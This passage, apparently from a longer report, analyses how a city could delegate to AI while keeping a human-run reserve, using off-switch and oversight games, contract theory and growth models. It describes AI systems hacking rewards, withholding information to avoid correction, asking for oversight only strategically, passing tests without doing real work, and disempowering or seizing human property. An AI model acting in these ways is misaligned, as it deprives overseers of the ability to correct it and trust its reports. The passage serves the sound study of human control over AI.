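Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply all this to the reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour in training. OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle round the targets that gave points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider such errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", for much the same reasons that contracts have gaps. Designers cannot think of everything, engineering is expensive, and nobody yet knows how to train a system for some goals.

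They also borrow a result from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that when a job has several parts, a strong reward for measurable work can draw effort away from work that is hard to measure. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may teach to the test. An AI system scored on the yearly cost of electricity would have a similar incentive to neglect the emergency plant, because that cost does not reflect the plant's readiness. This is a reason to keep the plant out of the AI's budget, no matter who owns the plant.

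The analogy between contracts and rewards is imperfect because human agents have interests of their own, while designers choose an AI's objective. In principle, then, an AI needs no incentive to cooperate. If that is right, the main drawback of human ownership in Hart's account disappears, because an AI manager would not lose motivation when the plant's ownership changed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that this difference between humans and AI may not last. Once training has given a system an objective that differs from what people want, each side gains by its own standard at the other's expense, and a sufficiently capable system might withhold information to stop people from changing its objective.

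Human contracts also rely on law and custom to fill their gaps. A worker paid for each box she carries across a room will walk around a vase in her way, even though her contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. Language models trained since 2018 on huge amounts of human writing can usually tell that breaking the vase would be wrong, so this difference has narrowed. But the worker also avoids the vase because she might have to pay for it or lose her job, and it isn't clear what would replace those penalties for an AI system. There may also be no custom to follow in a new kind of emergency.

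### The right to decide and the capacity to decide

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the capacity to get one's choice carried out. A manager who signs whatever a better-informed subordinate proposes has only formal authority. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them can gain real authority while managers keep the right to sign off. If the city's AI picks three budgets from the thousands it could have drawn up, it has made most of the choice before the councillors start to debate.

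Workload has the same effect. Suppose the AI makes 60,000 allocation decisions a day, and ten officials can each examine 30 of them properly. They examine 300 and approve the rest unread. The council then has formal authority over every decision but real authority over at most 0.5% of them. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a 2026 framework for handing tasks to AI systems, treats this as a question of "span of control", meaning how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. The officials could do better by examining the 300 riskiest decisions, but the AI is best placed to identify those.

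Better-informed officials would have more real authority, but in Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who expects a well-informed boss to intervene has less reason to find things out. The boss may therefore get more out of the subordinate by staying uninformed, since this makes a promise not to interfere believable. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield speculate that a strategic AI's incentive to share information might likewise depend on what it expects people to do with it. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) cites work in which an employer may refuse to delegate to a more accurate AI, because delegation would give staff less reason to invest in their own judgment. A city that wants a crew with good judgment in an emergency may have to let the crew make some decisions in ordinary times, even though it will make some of them worse than the AI would.

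The economist Wouter Dessein set out a standard rule in 2002, which is to delegate when the agent's preferences are close enough to one's own. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) objects that models like his assume the boss knows the agent's bias, which is unrealistic for AI systems. The council would have to judge how well the AI's goals match the residents', how accurate it is and how far its powers extend, with imperfect information about all three.

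### The off-switch game

People can keep a working veto only if the AI system does not disable it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models when a system would have an incentive to leave it in place. In the game, an AI system is considering an action. Its goal is to maximise value to a person, but it does not know how much the action is worth to them. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the system off. If the system is off, the value to the person is zero.

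Suppose the action is to reroute electricity during a storm. It is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and a person who looks at the plan can tell which. Acting alone is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

Waiting for a person who never errs is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the person stops the bad plan. The AI therefore does better by leaving the switch alone, even without obedience as a separate goal.

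Now let the person err at rate e, stopping good plans and approving bad ones equally often. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e,

which is more than 4 as long as e is below one third. People can be wrong quite often and still be worth asking.

The advantage of asking depends on the AI's uncertainty. If the plan is good with probability p, asking a person who never errs gains 20(1 − p), provided acting alone is better than switching off. Asking a person who errs with probability e is better than acting alone as long as e is below 2(1 − p)/(2 − p).

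| Probability that the plan is good | Acting alone | Asking a faultless person | Error rate below which asking pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | about 10% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | none |

An AI that is rightly certain its plan is good gains nothing by asking a person first, and it loses something if the person might wrongly stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an AI that is certain should defer only to a perfectly rational person. They give the example of a self-driving car carrying an unaccompanied toddler, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a different model, in which an AI dealing with a person of limited rationality will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

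For an AI whose estimate follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the gain from waiting as

σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ is how much more likely the person is to allow an action if it is worth slightly more, and C is the event that the person overrules the AI's best guess. The gain rises with the AI's uncertainty and with how well people respond to the action's actual value. It falls when people often overrule an AI that has good reason to expect a large benefit or a large loss.

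An overconfident AI makes the same calculation with the wrong odds. Suppose a plan has an 80% chance of being good, the AI puts the chance at 99%, and people err 10% of the time. The AI estimates that acting is worth 9.7 and waiting about 8.9, so it acts. At the true odds, waiting is the better choice, worth 6.8 compared with 4 for acting. An incomplete list of situations can easily produce this overconfidence. Designers cannot fix this by making the system as unsure as possible, because an underconfident AI stops being useful.

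Some of the same researchers raised an objection in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017). They study a robot that receives a series of orders, allows for mistakes in them, and works out what the person wants. They prove that if the robot's model of people is right, it never does worse on average than a robot that obeys every order, and it does better if people are not perfectly rational. As it learns, it comes to follow only correct orders. In the long run, its advantage over the obedient robot is largest when people's judgment is worst, so the council's mistakes would be a reason to let the AI overrule the council.

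The result can reverse when the robot's model leaves out something people care about. In simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks how often its own model would have led it to follow the first order it received. A sound model should nearly always have led it to do so. If the robot's model did not, the robot should keep obeying. This check worked in the simulations with a trial of ten orders. It would be less likely to detect a missing concern that matters only in a once-a-century flood, because ordinary orders would give no sign of it. Milli and colleagues advise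 aiming eventually for robots that decide when to obey, and erring on the side of obedience until then.

The council cannot learn from these models whether its own people are good enough to ask, because the models assume how much people err instead of measuring it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake, but officials with an hour to decide in an unfamiliar emergency may well err most when the stakes are highest. Officials may also stop good plans more or less often than they approve bad ones. If they stop good plans at rate s and approve bad ones at rate t, waiting in the storm example is worth 8(1 − s) − 4t. An official who approves everything has s = 0 and t = 1, which gives 4, the same as the AI achieves alone, so approving plans without reading them adds nothing to the outcome. Only experiments can show how close real overseers come to doing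 that.

The AI also has to choose to ask. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models an AI that can "play" or "ask" and a person who can "trust" or "oversee". The person cannot override an AI that plays, so safety depends on the AI voluntarily submitting to oversight. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) keeps this rule and gives each side private information. The person can then use a credible request for help to choose a correction. If the request isn't credible, she has to rely on what she believed before. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had suggested that an AI's willingness to seek human input might reveal how well its goals match ours. They added that counting requests would not be enough, because a badly aligned system could ask only when doing so would barely set back its own goals.

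### Why a veto needs a reserve behind it

The off-switch game sets the value of being off at zero. This doesn't affect the mathematics, since only the differences between outcomes matter, but it obscures the harm a shutdown can do. Suppose the city depends on the AI for water and electricity, and switching it off causes a loss of L on the same scale. A person who makes no mistakes will then stop the bad plan only if L is less than 20, and waiting is worth 8 − 0.2L. If L is above 20, the councillors still have their switch but no reason to use it, so waiting is worth 4, the same as letting the AI act alone.

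| Cost of switching off (L) | Asking a faultless person | Error rate below which asking pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 33% |
| 5 | 7 | 20% |
| 10 | 6 | 11% |
| 15 | 5 | about 5% |
| 20 or more | 4 | none |

A reserve lowers L. If a shutdown would cause a loss of 30 without the council's own plant and 5 with it, the plant raises the value of a faultless veto from 4 to 7 for each such decision. It also makes mistaken shutdowns less harmful, so the veto is worth having even if officials err almost 20% of the time. The reserve-share formula in the section on decision theory omits this benefit because it includes only the losses a reserve prevents when the AI systems break down. The veto is for cases where the systems are running normally but are about to do something the residents would regret.

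Hart makes the same point about ownership. Buying the coal mine would not be worth much if nobody could replace its manager, because she could still demand a huge raise for switching to cleaner coal. He and John Moore concluded in 1990 that assets should belong to the people who are indispensable to them. A council that owns a plant and can veto its operation, but depends on one AI system to run it, is in the same position as the mine's buyer. The theory implies that the council might as well let the AI own the plant, unless the council makes sure that the AI is not indispensable.

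Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegating decisions does not by itself disempower people, who may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

But the replacement does not have to be human. Hart's power plant could have protected itself by locating at an equal distance from several mines and paying more for transport. Similarly, the city could contract with several AI suppliers and keep its systems compatible with all of them. This is probably enough protection against a supplier that only wants more money, and it may well cost less than a crew. It helps less when a single cause makes all the suppliers' systems fail together, and *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) warns that the errors of AI agents might be more correlated than those of people.

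The council's veto lasts only as long as its reserve. If replacing the AI takes six weeks and the plant has fuel for two, the council will have to switch the AI back on after two weeks, on whatever terms are available.

Contract theory also offers a rule for when control should pass to people. Aghion and Patrick Bolton (1992) show that a manager and an investor may both do better if the manager has control in good times and the investor in bad ones. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg found such terms in contracts between start-ups and venture capitalists, where the investor may take control of the board if earnings fall below a set level, without having to prove that the manager broke a promise. The city could likewise let the AI run the grid until outages pass a fixed number of hours. Any written trigger could miss an unforeseen failure, so the council would also need the right to step in even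 if outages are below the limit.

### People, agents and platforms

Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, would leave AI agents the decisions that must be made very quickly, need heavy computation, depend on information available only on the spot, or are routine with clear measures and limited risk. People would keep long-term strategy, new tasks that call for value judgments, and decisions with serious or irreversible safety risks.

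The division is sensible for most cases, but some decisions fall on both sides of it. Opening a floodgate, for example, may be both urgent and irreversible. Miehling and colleagues themselves ask how anyone would detect many small decisions that add up to a large risk. An AI could draw down the city's fuel stock by one tank a week, and each withdrawal would be routine. They also ask how to hand a decision to a person early enough for that person to understand it.

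*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes adjusting an AI's authority continuously as evidence about it accumulates, instead of fixing the division of authority in advance. This suits daily decisions whose results people can check. It is less suited to rare emergencies, because if the AI does well through many ordinary years, the council could end up handing over emergency decisions too, which it had most reason to keep.

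Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, add a third party, the platform on which an agent acts. They ask who should control an AI agent that a user has authorised to shop, book or pay through the user's own account. If the platform can refuse all automated access, users and agent providers invest too little because they fear that the platform will later shut them out or demand a share of the gain. If users have an unconditional right to send an agent, the provider invests too little in safety because other people bear some of the harm. As a compromise, Zhang and Xu propose certifying agents that meet verifiable standards, such as limits on their activity, auditable records and a way for the user to withdraw permission. The platform could not refuse a certified agent merely because it is a machine. In their simulations, certification does better than either extreme, but they chose the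 parameters for illustration rather than estimating them from a real dispute.

If AI systems come to run the payment networks and the grid, people will be the ones who need guaranteed access. A crew that must ask the grid's AI operator for permission to connect its reserve generator is in the position of Zhang and Xu's user under platform control, and the council has the same reason to spend too little on the crew. A right to connect on published technical conditions would help, but it would depend on the operator honouring it. The hospitals and water pumps would therefore also need lines from the generator that work when the operator refuses to connect it to the rest of the grid.

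## Growth models: whether a human-held share lasts

The city's generator protects the hospitals only while the city can afford its fuel, parts and crew. Over decades, that depends on how fast the city's resources grow and how much everyone else can bid for the same things. Several models describe who would own what once machines do most of the work. In some, people keep nearly everything they start with, and in others their share shrinks towards zero. The results differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about who manages the assets and whether anyone can add to a holding that grows slowly.

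### Capital that reproduces itself

The AI researcher Paul Christiano begins with a model he calls naive. In it, this year's resources produce next year's, so whoever controls resources now controls what they produce. If all owners reinvest everything, the economy grows and the shares stay fixed, so a group with 1% of the world's resources today will still have 1% in a thousand years. If some owners spend part of their income, they gradually lose share to owners who save more.

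History has not worked like this. Christiano's main explanation is that people have been the most valuable resource, and nobody can own the next generation. A mill owner could leave his children the mill, but not the workers and inventors who would determine what it was worth. An owner of machines, however, can keep them and whatever they build. Christiano therefore thinks it plausible, though far from certain, that human-level AI would make the naive model roughly true and lock in the distribution of resources for a very long time.

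In this model, a one-tenth share stays at one tenth only if it earns the same return as everything else and nobody spends it. The council's reserve meets neither condition, because generators on standby earn no return and the city uses up fuel and grain in every emergency.

### Copying the other side's strategy

Christiano later considered a world in which people hold 99% of resources and AI systems with conflicting goals hold 1%. His strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy those systems could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an equivalent one that would gain them similar flexible influence. Flexible influence means resources and power that people can decide how to use later, when they know better what they want. The name comes from game theory, and people don't have to spy on the AI systems or literally copy their strategies.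 If the assumption holds, people should end up with about 99% of the influence.

Jessica Taylor's argument for that figure rests on symmetry. If an AI and 99 equally strong groups of people compete for shares of a prize of size 1, and every group adopts the AI's strategy, then the 100 players are interchangeable. Each can expect 1/100 of the prize, so the people together can expect 99/100. A cleverer strategy would not help the AI, because the groups would adopt that one too. But the argument assumes that the shares always add up to 1, so no player can destroy part of the prize. Taylor's theorems also cover only special games, and one theorem requires the coalition to know the other players' strategies in advance.

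Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail, although he thinks it is mostly true. Six of them matter for a reserve:

- People may be unable to build AI that pursues their goals as well as another AI pursues its own, since it is easier to train a system towards a goal that is easy to check.
- People are fragile. They need food, water and air, and an opponent that needs none of these can put them at risk.
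- An AI may persuade people to give up what they hold, and they can't shut out all persuasion without losing touch with the world.
- An opponent can bargain by threatening to destroy things people value, which breaks Taylor's condition of a fixed prize.
- Ninety-nine groups with different wishes may fail to coordinate.
- People also want to spend resources on living well, while an AI might invest everything.

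A human reserve makes people less fragile. For example, a threat to cut off electricity is weaker against a city with its own power plant. The reserve does little to solve problems of persuasion or coordination. It makes the last problem worse, because the reserve is one more thing that people hold for reasons other than growth.

Wei Dai, who has debated the assumption with Christiano at length, argues that it conflicts with keeping AI under control. A safely deferential AI would pursue what its users want in the near term, and users plan badly over decades. Dai compares them to someone playing chess against a superhuman program. The player may see that the program is getting the better position, but can respond only by handing every move to a program of their own. An AI that waited for its users' judgment would therefore lose, so people could compete only through an AI that left them little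 say.

Christiano replies that a user can ask the AI to acquire flexible influence and keep the user in control of it. Respecting people's near-term wishes therefore doesn't limit the AI to carrying out their small plans, such as starting a car company because they heard that cars are profitable. The AI can use all its foresight, and the user can decide later what the influence is for. Dai asks what happens if the user fails to recognise that some resource is valuable. Christiano answers that a user who expects other agents' resources to prove more useful would want the AI to gather those as well. This works only if the AI is trying to do what the user wants, which Christiano accepts is the most likely point of failure.

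Even if Christiano is right, his argument doesn't support a reserve that people run without AI. In it, people keep their 99% by controlling it through AI systems they trust, because people without AI can't match a superhuman investor. Resources that no AI directs will probably grow more slowly.

### The arithmetic of unequal growth

Suppose people's holdings grow by a factor G each year and AI holdings by a factor Q. If people start with a share s, then after t years their share is

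sRᵗ / (sRᵗ + 1 − s), where R = G/Q.

In the table, human holdings grow at 5% a year and AI holdings at 15%, with no transfers between them. The rates are illustrative.

| Human share at the start | After 20 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 51% | about 1% |
| 50% | 14% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | about 2% | 0.1% | 0.001% |

If AI holdings grow faster than human holdings, the human share shrinks, however large it was at first. A larger initial share takes longer to fall to any given level, but the gap in growth rates matters more. If human holdings grew at 5% a year and AI holdings at 7%, people who started with half of the total would still have 28% after 50 years.

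At 5% growth a year, these people's holdings are more than eleven times as large after 50 years, even though their share has fallen from 50% to 1%. Whether the smaller share is a loss depends on what they need the resources for. Growth in an AI economy elsewhere doesn't raise the hospitals' demand for electricity, so 20 megawatts may still be enough in 50 years, provided somebody still makes the spare parts. But river water and land are in fixed supply, and if everyone bids the same fraction of their wealth for them, people with 1% of the wealth will get about 1%. A city that expects this has a reason to own its water source and fuel supply outright and hold less of its reserve as cash.

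The reserve that backs the council's veto also has to grow, because a shutdown costs more as the AI systems run more of the city.

The reserve formula in the section on decision theory avoided the problem by assuming that the city restores the reserve to its chosen share every year. That takes a yearly transfer of h(1 − h)(a − b) of total wealth, where h is the share, a is the growth factor of AI-managed assets and b is that of the reserve. If the reserve is a tenth of two billion euros, and AI-managed assets grow by 10% a year while the reserve does not grow, the first transfer is 18 million euros. Without transfers, the reserve would still be worth 200 million after 20 years, but its share of the city's wealth would have fallen from 10% to 1.6%. To maintain the share after the first vote to set aside a tenth, the council therefore needs a lasting power to take money from the AI-managed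 part, through a tax, a fund or some other rule.

### Who inherits an automated economy

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, apply similar reasoning to rich and poor people. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because production has required both capital and labour. A third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands, so when the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. This kept capital's share of income in developed countries between about 20% and 40%.

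Robots that can replace workers remove this brake, because they stay useful as their numbers grow. Capital's share of income then rises towards 100%, and income becomes as unequal as ownership. The Gini coefficient runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one person has everything). In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and probably well above 0.9 for shares in public companies. Trammell and Patel expect nearly everything to go eventually to the heirs of those who start out richest, save the most, and invest roughly as the Kelly formula recommends.

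A reserve can be an advantage in this race. With a 1% yearly chance of losing everything under AI management, the same formula gave the city a reserve of 11%. In a normal year, a city with that reserve would grow by 8.9% and a rival with none by 10%. If they started equal and there was no failure for 50 years, the cautious city would have 38% of their combined wealth. But the chance of going that long without a failure is only about 60%, and a single failure would leave the rival with nothing. The cautious city wins in the long run if the danger is real and the rival hasn't used its lead to take over first.

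Several critics accept the logic but doubt the assumptions. In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht distinguishes a rising capital share from one that reaches 100%. For the share to reach 100%, either machines must replace people perfectly in every task or capital must grow without limit. Unlimited growth requires the return on capital to stay forever above the sum of depreciation and the 3–5% a year that savers want for waiting. If machines replace workers easily but imperfectly, the return falls towards some positive floor as capital accumulates, and whether capital keeps growing depends on whether that floor is above this sum.

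The progress that makes workers easier to replace also makes existing machines obsolete, which raises the hurdle. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, lose 30% of their value a year, compared with the usual rule of thumb of 5–10% for capital. For an economy made of such chips, the hurdle would be 33–35% instead of 8–15%. Albrecht grants that robots that build robots would counteract this by slowing the fall in returns and making replacement cheaper. Capital's share might then settle at 60% or 70%, but nobody has the data to determine which effect is stronger.

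Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, expects people to keep paying for human work because a human did it. He points out that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and about 1% two centuries later, and that new kinds of work replaced the old. If he or Albrecht is right, people would still earn wages and could refill a reserve without first owning the machines. The shift out of farming is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the machines that replaced farm workers could not also do the new jobs.

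The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a more basic criticism in *Dos Capital*. He lists Trammell and Patel's unstated assumptions, including that humans remain the main holders of capital, make sensible decisions while AI outthinks them, and can rely on others to respect their property at any scale. He says the conclusion is "basic math" given these assumptions. But if AI systems may own capital, the best returns will go to the systems that pursue returns, and those systems will end up with the capital. Trammell and Patel describe the winners as patient investors who can bind themselves to a plan, which fits an AI better than a human family. They also remark that it may be much easier to get AI systems to commit to a policy.

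### Two economies side by side

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, consider what happens if AI systems do own capital. In their model, output needs both physical capital, such as factories, robots and computers, and cognitive work by humans or AI, and neither can replace the other. When AI can do all the cognitive work and copy itself onto any available machine, cognitive work becomes plentiful and physical capital becomes the bottleneck. Capital's share of income then approaches 1, while the shares of human work and AI software approach zero.

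Growiec and colleagues then suppose that autonomous AI systems keep the proceeds of their services and buy capital, while respecting human property. If ζ is the fraction of capital that AI systems own, r the return and K the capital stock, people's pre-tax income from capital is (1 − ζ)rK. They expect ζ to approach 1. People would still own what they owned before, but it would become a tiny share of all capital as the AI economy grew rapidly and became more self-contained. They note that AI ownership has the same effect on people's income as foreign ownership.

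The production model of Growiec and colleagues doesn't by itself imply that the human share vanishes. If capital earns nearly all income, people who rent their machines to the AI economy should earn the same return as an AI owner, and in Christiano's naive model their share would hold as long as they saved as much. The share vanishes if people save less, earn less, or keep their capital out of the AI economy. Growiec and colleagues describe a human side that uses its own capital with human workers and perhaps simple AI tools, and they deliberately leave saving behaviour unspecified. This human economy is in effect one enormous human reserve, which doesn't share in the AI systems' growth because it stays independent of them.

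People can therefore let AI run what they own and keep pace, or keep independent control and fall behind. They could also put most of their assets under AI management and use the profits to refill a smaller reserve that they control themselves. This again depends on owners actually receiving the profits. Growiec and colleagues add that two economies on one planet may conflict over energy, land and minerals, and that sufficiently capable AI might then stop respecting human property.

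People can also lose resources while keeping legal title to everything they own. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models AI work that nobody checks because checking is impossible or exceeds the available budget. Such work can pass automated tests, meet its targets and bring in revenue without doing what people wanted. The model treats it as a predator that competes with human consumption and investment for the same surplus. The damage shows only later, when the resources are gone. A firm may still rationally accept the risk, since the AI is cheaper than a worker and other people bear part of the loss if it fails.

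For the city, this could be a flood barrier that looks finished in every report but fails in the first flood. The accounts would have overstated the city's wealth. If a third of the AI systems' 15% growth were of this kind, their real growth would be 10%, and people who started with half of everything would have 28% after 20 years instead of 14%. The larger share would help them little if much of their own wealth were in the same untested projects. A generator that the crew starts every month has at least passed a test that matters. The model describes how such a leak could grow but doesn't measure its current size.

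### AI that helps people while it needs them

A shrinking share could also change how AI systems behave, because in Lo and Zhao's model helping people is their insurance against shared failures. When people only restore AI systems after failures and offer no rewards in normal times, the share of AI activity that natural selection leaves devoted to serving people is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)k/(2s − 1),

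with 0 in place of any negative result and 1 in place of any result above 1. Here p is the chance of a failure in each cycle of training and deployment, and c is the fraction of its resources that an AI gives up by helping. The accuracy with which people restore the helpful systems and pass over the others is s, where 50% is guessing. Finally, k is the AI systems' capacity to restore themselves divided by people's capacity to restore them.

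Lo and Zhao illustrate the formula with p = 2%. Adding a cost of c = 5%, chosen here as an example, gives these results:

| Accuracy of human help (s) | AI's own capacity relative to people's (k) | Activity that serves people (f) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 40% |
| 90% | 0 | 28% |
| 90% | 0.1 | about 16% |
| 90% | 0.2 | 3% |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0 |

The ratio k can rise without any advance in technology. If people's capacity to help grows at 5% a year and the AI population at 15%, the help available to each AI system halves about every eight years. That would be enough to move the city from the third row of the table to the fourth. A reserve counteracts this if it contains what broken AI systems need, such as spare chips, electricity and technicians. A reserve of grain keeps people alive but doesn't give AI systems a reason to serve them.

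In the model, AI activity that serves people raises human population growth, and self-directed activity lowers it. If the two effects are equally strong, AI is a net benefit only when more than half of its activity serves people, a higher share than even the best case in the table. Lo and Zhao also find that people may stop targeting their help, because checking which systems deserve it takes resources, while everyone shares the benefit. Restrictions on harmful systems can replace the missing incentive for a time, but the good behaviour erodes once the restrictions end.

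Dependence also protects people if AI systems can't restore themselves at all. A decline in the human population then weakens the AI systems too, and in the model they cannot drive the human population to zero. These thresholds follow from the mathematics, but Lo and Zhao assume from the start that self-directed AI harms people, and harms them more as it becomes more abundant.

### Would ownership survive?

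All the models in which people keep a large share assume that owners receive what their property earns. The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts this even for a peaceful transition under the rule of law. He compares human investors in an AI economy with the landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and dominated politics at a time when the new industries needed enormous investment, yet within a century or two the aristocrats were a minor force.

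Millidge thinks the landowners failed for reasons that would apply again. Capital shifted from land to factories. Most of the growth went to new firms that existing owners couldn't easily buy into, and the industrialists understood the new businesses much better than the landowners did. Shareholders today also understand their companies less well than the managers do, and that gap would widen if the managers were AI systems working faster than any shareholder could follow.

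He adds that even a small leak is enough to push the human share towards zero. If people capture 99% of new value in each round of growth and AI systems keep 1%, the human share is multiplied by 0.99 each round and reaches half after 69 rounds. If people capture only half, their share is about 3% after five rounds. The share slides towards zero in these cases because nothing flows back to people. Suppose instead that people lose a fraction m of their share in each round but recover a fraction n of the AI systems' share through taxes or profits. The human share then settles at n/(m + n), which is 9% if m is 10% and n is 1%, and one half if both are 1%. Millidge expects most people to become richer as their share shrinks, and their political power to last longer than their economic power.

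*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) examines political power, the economy and culture. The economy now serves people partly because it depends on their labour and spending. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of American GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to paying for labour. If AI replaces human labour, money will by default stop flowing mainly to workers, and businesses will have less reason to produce what workers want.

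People who share this worry often compare the state's position with that of an oil-rich government. A government that lives on oil revenue doesn't need productive, taxpaying citizens and can ignore them. A government that lives on AI profits might do the same, and the council's yearly transfer would depend on the government's goodwill. Norway, the usual counterexample, has large oil revenues and a strong democracy, but it was a democracy before it found oil, so its example is a reason to build the institutions before the revenue arrives.

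Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They argue that redistribution should become easier once high pay is no longer needed to motivate hard work, and that people can have power without being needed for production. One source of such power is the ability to cause destruction, which technology may spread widely. In a comment on the essay, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replies that weapons such as engineered viruses threaten people far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. A state might also respond to such threats by restricting its citizens. Such leverage looks like a poor substitute for resources that people can use without hurting anyone.

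Other critics expect the legal system to stop protecting human owners. They argue that property rights are database entries that someone powerful has to enforce, and that a much more capable AI would have no need to honour them. Great wealth did not protect the Aztecs from a militarily stronger Spain. *Dos Capital* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on legal ownership for protection from superintelligent AI to waving an index card at the sea. Even an AI that followed the letter of the law could persuade people to sign away their property.

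Defenders of property rights have two main replies. The first is that the new economy could grow out of the old one if companies succeed in training AI systems to obey the law and serve their users. The second is that the people in charge of the change would be wealthy themselves, and there might not be time to design a replacement for money. The first reply assumes that the training works, and critics point to AI systems that cheat on programming tasks as a sign that it doesn't yet work reliably.

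The second reply is that many separate AI systems would want their property to be secure from one another, so they would have a reason to respect human property even if they didn't care about people. If they robbed one group, every other group would wonder whether it was next. Similarly, societies don't confiscate the savings of everyone over 80, although the rest of the population easily could. The comparison is imperfect, because most people expect to be old one day and no AI expects to become human. Mowshowitz also notes that powerful groups have often taken the property of a wealthy but weak group while respecting each other's. The reply is strongest while AI systems and people own things together through the same companies and rely on the same courts, because an attack on human ownership would then put AI holdings in doubt too.

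The growth models cannot settle this dispute because they all assume that property rights are enforced. A reserve that people operate depends less on enforcement than shares do, since the crew can start the generator without a court order or a dividend. But the reserve is still a building in a known location, and it would not survive an opponent willing and able to seize it.

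## Moral and political arguments against a human reserve

Some residents would vote against the council's motion even if the reserve worked as intended, so that the crew could run the plant, the human share lasted, and nobody seized it. They might think that a reserve wrongs or provokes the AI systems, gives too much power to whoever holds it, or causes more deaths than it prevents.

### Do AI systems have a claim on resources?

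The AI researcher Matthew Barnett distinguishes violent from peaceful human disempowerment. In the peaceful kind, people's share of wealth and power falls, but nobody robs or kills them. Many landed aristocrats, for example, grew richer during the Industrial Revolution even as their class lost its dominance. Barnett sees nothing wrong with this shift in itself, because he thinks a being's right to freedom depends on the kind of mind it has, whatever that mind is made of. We let children grow up, earn money and become powerful. If an AI has a mind as sophisticated as an adult's, he argues, its hardware is no reason to refuse it the same freedom.

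Barnett asks readers to imagine parents who have a child genetically engineered to serve them. The law protects the child from abuse, but if the child starts to want anything else, even something as harmless as collecting paperclips, the parents may have those wishes rewritten. Most people would find this horrifying, and Barnett thinks much AI research treats AI systems this way. He thinks protecting AI systems from cruelty would not be enough, because they still could not pursue their own aims.

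Nobody knows whether any AI system has interests of this kind. Barnett thinks having meaningful preferences is enough. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that some philosophers require consciousness, that others also require the ability to feel pain or pleasure, and that scientists have competing theories of consciousness. Even a firm answer would not settle who should control resources now, since infants and animals matter morally but control no resources. Barnett replies that advanced AI systems, unlike infants, may soon plan better than we do.

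Even if he is right about their minds, his argument counts against a ban on AI systems owning anything, which the council's motion does not impose. The city's AI systems manage resources that belong to the residents, and a manager does not gain a claim to a client's money by investing it well. The council could keep its tenth and also let AI systems own what they earn.

Refilling the reserve creates a conflict. At the growth rates used earlier, keeping it at a tenth of the total takes 18 million euros in the first year, a tenth of the 180 million that the AI-managed assets earn. If AI systems owned those assets, this would be a 10% tax on their gains for the benefit of people. Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell's co-author, notes that Americans with six-figure incomes already give up roughly 20% of what they earn to support older people. The burden would therefore not be unusual, though those older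 people once paid such taxes themselves.

A fair division of resources between people and AI systems would also need a way to count the AI systems. *How to Count AIs* describes an AI agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection and could then be counted as one agent or eighteen. If every mind had an equal claim, an AI could increase its share by copying itself. In a city of 100,000 residents, a system running as 900,000 copies would have 90% of the claims. Any claim AI systems have to resources must therefore rest on something other than their number, such as what they have earned.

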